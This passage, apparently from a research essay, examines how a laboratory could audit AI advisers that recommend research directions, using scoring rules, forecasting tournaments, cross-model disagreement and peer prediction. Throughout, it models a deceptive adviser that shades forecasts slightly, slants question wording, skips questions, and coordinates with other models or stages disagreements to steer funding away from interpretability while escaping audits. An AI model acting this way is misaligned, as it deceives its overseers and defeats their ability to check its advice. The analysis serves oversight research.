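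A steering adviser with an honest rival can't get the detector rejected by underrating it, because the laboratory follows the rival's 80% rating. It could instead rate the test questions at 81%, which also loses it about 0.012 points. The laboratory could check that rating, because it would fund the test questions and see how often such projects succeed. But it would need about 110 outcomes to distinguish 81% from 70%, which would take 16 years at seven interpretability choices a year.

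*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) applies the same idea to omitted information. In its example, new software has a 75% chance of meeting its target, compared with 70% for the old software, but it also has a 20% chance of a major failure, compared with 5%. A summary that gives only the chances of success is accurate, but it would lead the user to choose the new software, when knowing the risk of major failure would make them keep the old.

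One paper proves that no general scoring rule can reliably get a single adviser to provide every distinction that matters and no others. Its solution is to ask a second adviser to add detail. The first adviser earns more for a shorter summary but loses heavily if the added detail changes the decision. The first adviser therefore does best by giving the shortest summary that leads to a decision no further detail would change. In another version, the first adviser can reply with more detail that changes the decision back.

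Hudson and colleagues tried this on code. Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a weaker model choose between two programs without seeing their code. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Strongly worded requests for brevity reduced this to just under two, but the weaker model then made worse choices. Describing the scoring rules to Opus 5 gave better combinations of brevity and accuracy than the ordinary requests.

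This is encouraging for summaries, but Opus 5 had no apparent reason to hide anything in this task. The method also starts from a fixed list of options, so it could reveal a neglected risk of the test questions but would miss the cheaper six-week version of the detector if nobody had listed it.

### Keeping the advice out of the grading

Someone also has to decide whether a funded project succeeded. If a language model does this after reading the adviser's case for the project, the adviser can influence its own grade. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes that advice should be able to influence the funding decision but not the evidence used to grade the adviser, a separation it calls *settlement factorization*.

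Grading the result in a separate model call from the decision does not make the grade independent if the grader sees the advice, a summary based on it, or criteria that the adviser helped write. A laboratory could fix the criteria beforehand and show the grader only the project's results. Della Penna also suggests hidden tests and later audits.

Some influence may remain, so he works out how much a payment scheme can tolerate. Truthful advice is the adviser's best policy if:

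m > D + 2Lε

Here m is the smallest amount by which truth outscores a lie when the grading is clean, D is the most the adviser could gain from changing the decision, and L is the range of possible payments. The leakage, ε, is the largest possible difference between a verdict's probability under the actual grading and its probability under clean grading. The factor of two accounts for both the influence of the adviser's report on the grading and the adviser's opportunity to pander to a grader's existing bias.

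For example, suppose truth outscores any lie by 0.3, the outside interest is 0.1, payments range from 0 to 1 and leakage is 0.05. The right side is then 0.2, which is less than 0.3, so the AI does better by telling the truth. If leakage is 0.2, the right side rises to 0.5, and truth is no longer guaranteed to be the AI's best choice.

Larger payments can outweigh an outside interest but not leakage. Multiplying the payments by c changes the condition to c(m − 2Lε) > D. With leakage of 0.05, payments five times as large would match an outside interest of 1. With leakage of 0.2, m − 2Lε is negative, so no multiplier is enough, and larger payments could make manipulation more profitable.

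Random audits reduce leakage directly. If the laboratory uses clean grading with probability p, leakage falls from ε to (1 − p)ε. In the example with leakage of 0.2, the laboratory would have to audit more than half the projects. The adviser must not be able to influence which projects are audited, or it will lie about the ones that aren't.

The condition is very hard to meet for small lies. A truthful forecast would score only 0.012 higher than the 69% forecast, so if payments range over one point, leakage would have to stay below 0.6 percentage points even if the adviser had no outside interest. Clean grading also can't show how an unfunded project would have turned out, so a laboratory would still need random choice, a second adviser or some other source of evidence.

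### Does the adviser care about its score?

Chen and Kash state that their expert cares only about the score, and Hudson and colleagues make the same assumption about reward. Boutilier and Della Penna allow the adviser to have other interests, but the adviser must still value the payment enough to give them up.

A paid consultant presumably wants the fee, but a language model that a laboratory rents has no obvious use for points. Its developer has also usually finished training it before the laboratory's projects produce results. The threat of replacement might matter to some models, but relying on it would require another assumption about what they want.

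Opus 5 responded to a description of the scoring rules, although Hudson and colleagues ran only its first move and gave it no reward. This shows that the model can follow an instruction to maximize a score, but a model with a hidden preference might not give up that preference for points.

A developer could use the scores as rewards in training, which might work whether or not the model already tends to seek high scores. But this would take far more outcomes than 50 choices a year can provide, so the training would have to use short experiments or simulations. The model might also learn to give honest advice only when it predicts the advice will be scored.

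Random choice is useful even if the adviser ignores its score, because it lets the laboratory see what happens to projects the adviser recommended against. For this purpose, the auditor can compare forecasts with outcomes without multiplying any score by ten. The only requirement is that the adviser can't predict or influence the random choices.

If the adviser always steers the laboratory away from interpretability, giving the lower-rated project a 10% chance of funding would test about 0.7 rejected interpretability projects a year. If the adviser gave each of these projects a 10% chance of success when the true chance was 80%, three tests would probably expose the error, and they would take about four years. If it gave them a 69% chance instead, the auditor would need about 130 tests, which would take more than 180 years. Pooling results from 23 laboratories that use the same adviser would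 shorten this to about eight years.

Using the scores as an incentive can also make them less useful as evidence. A laboratory has to tell the adviser about the random tests for them to discourage lying, but an adviser that still tries to steer the laboratory will then have a reason to say 69% instead of 10%.

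## Can forecasting tournaments check advice whose results are years away?

In a forecasting tournament, many forecasters give probabilities for the same events, and the organizers score their forecasts once the outcomes are known. An auditor could get results from a tournament much sooner than from the laboratory's own projects, because each project raises smaller questions, some of which a cheap pilot or another laboratory's work may answer within months.

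### Breaking a direction into short questions

Suppose the laboratory wants to know which project will do more to reveal hidden behavior in the AI models of three years from now, the detector or the test questions. Nobody can score a forecast about that soon, if ever. The auditor could ask for forecasts on these questions instead:

| Question | Answer due within | "Yes" favors |
|---|---|---|
| Will a pilot detector on a small model catch 80% of concealed answers, with at most 5% false alarms? | 2 months | Detector |
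| Will it still do so after the small model has had further training? | 4 months | Detector |
| Will an outside group reproduce the result behind the detector on a large model? | 6 months | Detector |
| Will 200 new test questions separate a model trained to conceal facts from the same model without that training? | 3 months | Test questions |
| Will another laboratory adopt those questions? | 6 months | Test questions |
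| Will a newly released model answer 95% of them correctly, making them too easy? | 6 months | Detector |

Before anyone makes a forecast, the auditor should set the thresholds and deadlines and name the person who will judge the answers. Otherwise, people could argue afterwards about whether the detector "worked".

The pilot is a small, six-week version of the detector, so the laboratory would learn something about the detector even if it rejected the full project. Six questions for each of the seven interpretability choices would give 42 outcomes a year, though related outcomes would not count as independent.

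Forecasters can look for precise questions whose answers would be evidence about the vague question that matters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls this approach "Bayesian question clustering", according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. When AI Impacts described the idea, Tetlock had not yet tested how well it works.

### Does forecasting skill last?

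IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a large tournament from 2011 to 2015 on world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within a given three-month period. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 of the project's volunteers through 199 questions over two years. The questions stayed open for an average of 109 days.

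The average volunteer's forecast was on the right side of 50% on three days out of four. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted only about 15 questions each. On the remaining questions, the two groups' scores stayed more than half a standard deviation apart.

The project also put its top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all volunteers' scores in successive years was 0.65. Some of this consistency may come from the teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

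A few dozen questions can therefore reveal a good deal about skill. But judging one adviser is harder than comparing groups of 100 people, because luck averages out across a large group. Even a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half the variation in the next year's scores unexplained.

### AI forecasters against the best people

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones on questions that resolve within months. Superforecasters once had a clear lead on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity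 with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' scores in this comparison come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute also says that its comparison grows less reliable with time.

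Questions taken from prediction markets pose another problem, because forecasters can see the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Forecasters can score well on these questions by copying a good price, but no such price exists for a laboratory choosing between a detector and a set of test questions.

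The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the first problem by having people and AI systems, or bots, forecast at the same time. It also hides the human forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered 99 of the same questions, including how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bot team trailed the professionals by 1.25 points per question, compared with 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025.

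*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reported a gap of only 0.26 points between professionals and bots in the summer tournament, far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Bots also held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus contest in August, according to de Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

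Auditors can therefore compare the adviser's forecasts with those of a competing AI forecaster, which they can expect to be good at short-range questions. These tournaments are weaker evidence of how well it would judge research directions, because a forecaster can use the long published history of Tesla deliveries but has no such history for a new kind of detector.

### Forecasting the results of research

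Some tournaments are about research itself. In a replication market, people trade contracts that pay out if a new team gets the same result as a published study, so the price works as a forecast. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran such markets on psychology studies in *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research* (2015). If a final price above 50% counts as a forecast that the study will replicate, and one below 50% as a forecast that it won't, the markets were right about 29 of 41 replications (71%). This is a modest success, since always betting on failure would have been right about 60% of the time.

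A market could price the third question in the table, about the result behind the detector. This would be useful if the adviser kept telling the laboratory to wait for a replication, because the price would show how much doubt there really was. But the price wouldn't show whether a detector built on a sound result would be worth having.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how many times online workers would press keys under 15 different incentives. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Citations, academic rank and experience did not correlate with accuracy. As a group, experts predicted the number of key presses better than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives.

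The ranking result matters for checking prioritization advice because a forecaster who knows roughly how well projects go in general can score well for accuracy without knowing which of two projects is better. The auditor should also score how often the adviser puts the more successful option first. Wen and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues tested language models on predicting the direction of an experiment's result, which is closer to what the laboratory needs, but those experiments were much smaller than a research program.

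### From months to years

Most evidence from forecasting tournaments is about events less than a year away. In earlier research, Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell toward chance for events about five years away. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to questions about human extinction, where feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins are hard to find.

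The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to find out whether short-term accuracy could help anyway. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI made forecasts for both the next few years and the rest of the century, and tried to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes.

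The correlations between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, so the better forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others. People who disagreed about the long run therefore could not settle the matter by comparing their scores. Short-term skill may still be useful over longer periods, but nobody knows the long-run outcomes yet.

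The laboratory could face the same problem. Two advisers might be equally accurate about six-month pilots even though one thinks interpretability will be essential in ten years and the other thinks it will be useless. The tournament would give the laboratory no reason to prefer either.

It also shows how an average score can hide errors in one area from an auditor, even when the forecasters aren't trying to mislead anyone. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The benchmarks included the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

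Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. An auditor should include formulas like these in any tournament, because if most pilots fail, an adviser could get a respectable score by always predicting failure.

Simulations can produce long-range results without years of waiting. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 language models reports on simulated worlds, including a city, a game of rival civilizations and an epidemic. The researchers then ran each world forward many times to find the true probability of each event. In the city, the models' error on numerical forecasts rose from 0.028 at three years ahead to 0.050 at ten years, where zero is the error of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. In the civilization game, the models gave figures that outcomes 150 turns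 ahead should have exceeded at most 25% of the time. The outcomes exceeded those figures 56% of the time.

The epidemic simulation also showed what happened both with and without a vaccination campaign, a comparison that laboratories can't make for projects they reject. But no comparable simulator exists for AI safety research. A model may also have no reason to lie about an imaginary epidemic, so its forecasts there are weak evidence of how honest it would be about interpretability.

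Even if the adviser's short-term forecasts are excellent, someone has to decide what they imply for the long run. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the detector is the better project. The adviser thinks that each of the first three questions in the table has an 80% chance of a "yes" if the detector is better, and a 40% chance if it isn't. It therefore forecasts 60% for each question. If all three answers are "yes", and they are otherwise independent, each one doubles the odds in favor of the detector. The odds rise from even to 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%.

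An adviser that wants the detector rejected could also forecast 60%, but say that a "yes" has a 63% chance if the detector is better and a 57% chance if it isn't. It might explain that success on small models means little for large ones. Three "yes" answers would then raise the chance that the detector is better only to 57%:

(0.63 / 0.57)³ ≈ 1.35, and 1.35 / (1 + 1.35) ≈ 57%

Both advisers get the same score on every question. They disagree about what the answers mean, and the tournament doesn't test that.

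The auditor could also ask each adviser how likely it is that all three answers will be "yes". The first should say 29% and the second 22%, because the second sees less connection between the answers. But it would take about 300 such sets of questions to tell which figure was right. The laboratory does better to ask the advisers how they think the answers are connected before the answers arrive, and to have several people who know the field criticize what they say.

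### Grading forecasts against other forecasts

*Reciprocal scoring* is a way to reward forecasts on questions that may never resolve. The organizers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and score each person by how well they predict the other group's typical answer. If that answer is the median m, a forecast of f might earn a penalty of:

(f − m)²

A forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating their best guess of m. If they expect the other group to work hard and report honestly, their own honest estimate of the truth is usually the best guide to that group's answer. Everyone then has a reason to investigate the question, even though nobody will ever learn the true answer.

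*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two studies of reciprocal scoring. In the first, researchers randomly assigned people to be scored against outcomes, to be scored reciprocally, or to give their opinions without scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than unscored opinions. It was slightly less accurate than scoring against outcomes, but that difference wasn't significant, and the two scored groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. The second study concerned something nobody could observe, so it demonstrated how to use reciprocal scoring but couldn't test its accuracy.

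The review points out a weakness in the first study. If participants thought they were predicting a more skilled group, they had a stronger reason to be truthful than if they were predicting equals. Two panels of similar AI models would be equals, so they would lack that stronger reason.

The method also fails if the two groups share a bias. Suppose a detector has an 80% chance of success, but both groups have read the same discouraging papers and say 50%. Neither group is penalized, but a forecaster who knows the true figure and states it receives a penalty of 0.09. So if the adviser is better informed than the panel, reciprocal scoring rewards it for withholding what it knows.

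Reciprocal scoring is more useful for spotting a biased adviser when the panel is unbiased. If an honest panel estimates 80% and the adviser estimates 50%, the auditor can see the gap immediately and ask for an explanation. The gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bias, because the adviser might be right and the panel wrong.

### Predicting what researchers will study

Another way to avoid a long wait is to check whether other researchers take up an adviser's ideas. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* with IdeaForecastBench, which they built from machine-learning papers. A model reads papers on one of 52 topics, published up to a given date, and proposes five ideas. A program then searches papers from roughly the next four months for the ten most similar to each idea, and a second model judges whether any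 of the ten matches it.

The researchers ran 624 such tests on each system. The best system used a 14-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5, which wrote its ideas from a short summary of recent papers. At least one of its five ideas matched a later paper in 95% of tests, compared with 76% for the larger GPT-4.1 using the same method.

Some of Qwen2.5's lead may come from vagueness. Its ideas scored as broader in a separate rating made without looking at later papers. The broadest ideas in the study matched a later paper 41% of the time, compared with 21% for the narrowest. Li and colleagues can't say how much of the lead this explains. Matches are also hard to judge. In an earlier study, eight people agreed about which papers matched which ideas only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

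The larger problem for an auditor is that the test doesn't measure an idea's scientific value, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. An adviser could score well by proposing whatever was already becoming fashionable. The laboratory might gain more from a good project that everybody else was neglecting, but the test would count that project as a failed forecast.

A widely used adviser could also make its forecasts come true. Suppose 200 laboratories ask it for ideas, and it proposes one that none of them would have pursued otherwise. If each laboratory has a 2% chance of following the suggestion and publishing a paper, the chance that at least one does is:

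1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The adviser would look like an excellent forecaster because it had influenced the outcome. Discouragement could have the same effect. If the adviser told all 200 laboratories that interest in interpretability was fading, some would leave the field and the forecast would come true.

This could not have affected the results of Li and colleagues, who tested the models on papers that other people had already written. The models might have seen some of those papers in training, however. With a live adviser, the auditor could record the adviser's forecasts in secret and withhold its advice from a random half of the laboratories. If an idea caught on only among laboratories that received the advice, the advice probably caused the idea's success. This would require many laboratories to cooperate, and ideas would still spread between them through papers and conferences.

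### Who writes the questions?

IARPA chose the questions in its tournament without input from the competing teams. If a laboratory lets its adviser write the questions, the adviser could mislead it even when every forecast is honest. A laboratory might still want to do this, because turning a vague research plan into clear questions is tedious work that language models do well.

The adviser could make one research direction look more promising than another by choosing which thresholds to forecast, even if its forecasts are accurate. If the pilot detector has a 70% chance of catching 80% of concealed answers and a 5% chance of catching 99%, the adviser could ask only about the 99% threshold. For the test questions, it could ask whether they will reveal any difference between two models, which has a 90% chance. The laboratory would then see a 5% forecast for the detector and a 90% forecast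 for the test questions.

The adviser could also leave out an important question. The table includes a question about whether the detector will work after further training, but not about whether it will work on a model that has learned to hide its internal activity from detectors. The answer might decide whether the detector is worth building. If nobody asks, the adviser could score perfectly on the other six questions without revealing what it thinks about this one.

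Letting an adviser skip questions raises a similar problem. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project chose which questions to answer. When they skipped one, the feedback they saw during the tournament used the average score of others in their group for that question. Under that rule, an adviser could skip every question about interpretability and still keep a good overall score. An auditor should require an answer to every question and report the scores for each research area separately.

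Supporters of each project could write forecasting questions about both projects before seeing the adviser's forecasts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) looks ahead to tournaments that test the competing views behind policy debates. A laboratory could do something similar on a small scale by looking for questions on which supporters of the detector and supporters of the test questions expect different answers. If both sides give the same forecast, the result is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

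*A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022) proposes a scheme for scientists, called *Ex Quaerum*, that gives points for accurate predictions and for writing clear questions that could settle open debates. This should produce better questions, but someone still has to think of them first. Researchers in a neglected area are the most likely to know which questions are missing, and a laboratory that has followed slanted advice for years may no longer employ any of these researchers.

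A tournament is a good test of an adviser's forecasting skill. If the adviser accurately forecasts the results of pilots and replications, including those in interpretability, any bad recommendations it makes about interpretability are less likely to be due to ignorance.

Honesty is harder to establish, because the adviser may care about the funding decision but not the tournament. An adviser that wants the laboratory to neglect interpretability loses nothing by accurately forecasting the result of a two-month pilot, and its accuracy may persuade the laboratory to trust it when it says the field has no long-term future.

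## Does disagreement among AI advisers expose a misleading one?

A laboratory can put the same question to several AI advisers and compare their answers without waiting for any project to finish. If one adviser keeps ranking interpretability low and the others do not, the auditor has a reason to examine that adviser. The strength of that reason depends on how often honest advisers disagree, which depends on how similar their mistakes are.

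### Why independent advisers help

If honest advisers each pick the better of two projects 64% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three is right about 70% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 about 87%. Replacing one of the 15 with an adviser that recommends the project it judges worse lowers the majority's accuracy only to about 84%.

Correlated errors remove most of that benefit. Suppose each adviser scores a project, and its error is the gap between its score and the project's true value. Let σ² be the variance of one adviser's error and ρ the average correlation between two advisers' errors. The average of k scores then has an error variance of:

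σ² × (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k)

The part of the error that is peculiar to each adviser cancels out as k grows, but the shared part remains. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, convert this into the number of independent advisers that would do equally well:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 15 advisers and a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, the effective number of advisers is 15/9.4, or about 1.6. Adding more advisers barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

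### How similar are real models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure would have been 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

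The formula needs a correlation, and that 60% isn't one. A closer figure comes from another part of the study, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. This is probably too high, because Kim and colleagues measured the errors against human ratings. Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in such reference ratings looks exactly like an error that all the models share.

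Other estimates are lower. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge true and false claims and found error correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.4, depending on the method. They also cite Kohli's finding that nine leading models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 under the formula. None of these studies involved choosing between research directions.

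*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows that when models share mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. On 305 multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

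Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues are a little harsh in concluding that voting does not help. A laboratory that didn't know which model was best would have gained from voting, though it would have gained more from identifying the best model.

Getting advice from different companies' models is a weak remedy for shared errors. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. In the legal test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini's than like Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

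Choosing models by how they write may work better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to the same open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' answers became when a program compressed them together. After they removed the effects of answer length and character frequency, this measure modestly predicted which models would make the same mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions. Adding differences in the answers' meaning did not improve the prediction.

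When Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models this way, majority voting gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than it did with equally capable groups. An auditor could use this method without knowing any correct answers, but it removes only a small share of the common errors.

### Research agents choose the same projects

Shared judgment also affects which projects get done. In *Dear autonomous researcher*, Fantl (2026) reports an experiment in which 120 AI agents each chose a project in AI safety. Their choices overlapped about as much as if they had been spread evenly over 60 projects. When the agents instead listed options, weighted them by promise and used a random number generator to choose, the equivalent number of projects rose to about 890. This number can exceed the number of agents, presumably because it reflects how rarely two choices coincide. Listing options and then picking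 a favorite did not clearly help, so the improvement came from the random draw.

Similar crowding occurs within a single project. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents improving a language model. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public dataset as their main training data, and none ran a controlled comparison with another source. They looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets available. The agents could read one another's files, so copying may explain some of the overlap, but later attempts to diversify also failed. *Athanor* cites a study by Anthropic that describes the same tendency among agents that share a model and a context.

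Using different models widens the search only slightly. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas with five models and five agent systems, all instructed to be original. They measured breadth as the average distance between texts on the same research area, using a program that places texts with similar meanings close together. The average distance was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, still closer together than human papers.

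A misleading adviser could exploit the similarity between AI models. If 200 laboratories consult similar models that share a slight preference for test questions over detectors, detectors could be neglected everywhere. Each laboratory that sought a second opinion would get similar advice and be reassured.

One remedy is to reward unpopular ideas directly. *Agora* (2026), a shared memory for research agents, ranks past work partly by how few other contributions resemble it, to keep agents from all building on the same top-scoring result. In the invented laboratory, such a bonus would help a neglected interpretability project even if nobody knew why the adviser had ranked it low.

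### One biased adviser among honest ones

Return to the adviser that reverses its judgment on all seven interpretability choices each year, and compare it with one honest adviser. If both would honestly be right 64% of the time, and ρ is now the correlation between their being wrong, two honest advisers disagree with a probability of:

2 × 0.64 × 0.36 × (1 − ρ)

The reversing adviser disagrees with the honest adviser whenever its own honest opinion would have agreed. Like the tests on track records, the last column of the table uses a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection.

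| Correlation between honest advisers' errors | Two honest advisers disagree | A reversing adviser disagrees with an honest one | Interpretability choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 54% | about 320 (45 years) |
| 0.25 | 35% | 65% | 22 (3 years) |
| 0.6 | 18% | 82% | 6 (under a year) |

Correlated errors make a panel less accurate but a dissenting member much easier to notice. At a correlation of 0.6, the auditor could flag any adviser that dissents on four or more of a year's seven choices. This would catch the reversing adviser 97% of the time and raise a false alarm 2.5% of the time. The auditor wouldn't have to wait for any project to finish, whereas checking the same adviser against outcomes took almost four years.

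Human experts are closer to the top row. The researchers Wen and colleagues recruited agreed with their panel's majority little more often than if they had each tossed a coin, and reviewers of strong grant proposals often disagree about which to fund. Dissent about a research direction is therefore common among such experts.

An adviser that always recommends the project outside interpretability would disagree with an honest one about half the time, if the honest one favors each side equally often. All those disagreements would go against interpretability. Honest differences of opinion should go both ways, so five in a row against interpretability would have only a 3% chance. With the misleading adviser, the laboratory would see five such disagreements in about ten choices.

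If only two advisers disagree, the auditor can't tell which one is biased. With more advisers, the auditor could suspect the dissenter, but the dissenter may be right. In the legal test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer lost the vote on about 14% of the questions.

An honest adviser with unusual training is also likely to fail the one-year test. If its mistakes were unrelated to the others', it would disagree with them 46% of the time, and the test would flag it 41% of the time. Yet this adviser would add the most to the panel's accuracy, and dismissing it would leave a panel whose members are more alike.

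Advisers can also disagree because they have different jobs. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes an automated system in which three AI judges scored research proposals for method, value and boldness. The method and value judges' scores were within a point of each other on average, while the boldness judge's were roughly twelve points lower. The designers could not tell whether that judge was too strict or bold proposals were scarce, and suggested scoring the same proposals again with modified instructions.

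A misleading adviser might avoid detection by discouraging interpretability research only when it expects the other advisers to do the same. It would then have far fewer opportunities to change a decision, so a second opinion can limit the harm even if the auditor never identifies the biased adviser.

### A bias that every adviser shares

If all the advisers learned from the same discouraging papers, they might all underrate interpretability projects by ten points. Accurate advisers would give the same scores if the projects really were ten points worse. Afrin and Shihab use this equivalence to prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all judges. An auditor needs outside evidence, such as an experimental result or the judgment of someone with a different source of information.

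Low disagreement is therefore what the auditor would see from advisers that are all right and from advisers that are all wrong in the same way. Gorbett and colleagues call it *false agreement* when two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these mistakes, then:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. That rate rises to about 4.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to about 3.3% if the correlation is 0.26. In one of the study's comparisons, these were the average correlations within and between model families, respectively. The actual rates of false agreement in that comparison were similar, 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them, because the models' own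 error rates mattered at least as much as the correlations.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some of these errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept a statement and also its opposite, both are certainly wrong about one of the two. But models that consistently prefer the wrong statement never contradict themselves, and a steady bias against interpretability would be of this sort. (Contradictions within a single adviser's answers are a separate test.)

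They also trained programs to detect, from the models' internal activity, when the models agreed on a wrong answer. Given one wrong agreement and one correct one, the best program could tell which was which 82% of the time, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new kinds of questions. A laboratory that rents its AI advisers usually has no access to this activity.

### Copies and conspirators

Asking ten copies of one model is little better than asking one. If all ten recommend the test questions, the laboratory learns that the model's preference is stable. If they split six to four, the model is probably close to indifferent, which is useful to know if its recommendation sounded confident. Neither result shows whether the model is honest, since a steering model's copies would all have the same aim.

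Separate models can also give matching advice because they read the same sources. To promote the random-draw method, Fantl's group placed a link to a letter about it in the search results of about 5,300 research agents. Changing the letter's title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that used the method from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. The group's purpose was benign, but a web page that disparaged interpretability might influence several advisers at once, and the laboratory would see seemingly independent models agree.

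Deliberate coordination is harder to rule out than it used to be. Tieman and Markou mention a 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Although the case involved a computer intrusion rather than research advice, it shows that using many agents is not a safeguard by itself.

Advisers that coordinate could disagree normally about the 43 choices in which they have no stake and agree on the other seven. The auditor could compare the two rates of disagreement. At a correlation of 0.25, two honest advisers would agree on all seven choices about 5% of the time, so unanimity would be somewhat suspicious. At 0.6, they would do so 24% of the time, so unanimity would be very weak evidence of coordination. Advisers that coordinate carefully could also stage a few disagreements, with the one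 that supports interpretability making the weaker case.

Keeping the advisers from communicating would prevent explicit coordination. It would do nothing about copies that reach the same decision separately.

### Paying advisers to predict one another

Economists have tried to reward honesty in reports that nobody can check. In *peer prediction*, an adviser earns more when its report helps predict another adviser's report. A similar method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answer.

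Rewarding plain agreement would not work, because two advisers could agree every time by always giving the same answer. One version of peer prediction therefore subtracts a baseline:

reward = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

Suppose the laboratory records each recommendation as "interpretability" or "other", and honest advisers choose each half the time. Two advisers that always answer "other" agree every time, whether on the same question or different ones, so they score 0 points. Honest advisers that are right 64% of the time and make independent mistakes agree 54% of the time on the same question and 50% on different ones, so they score 4 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they score 32 points.

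The honest advisers earn more in the correlated case, although they are no more accurate, because the reward increases with anything they have in common, including their mistakes. Two advisers could earn even more by ignoring the projects' merits and recommending whichever project had the longer plan. If each project had the longer plan half the time, they would agree on every shared question and on half of the different ones, earning 50 points.

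As with reciprocal scoring, an adviser would have no reason to report something that only it knew. Related statistical methods estimate advisers' error rates from how often they agree. Gorbett and colleagues point out that these methods usually assume advisers' errors are independent given the right answer, so they fail when models share errors. Like every other scoring scheme, peer prediction works only if the adviser values the reward more than the outcome it wants.

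### Advisers with opposed interests

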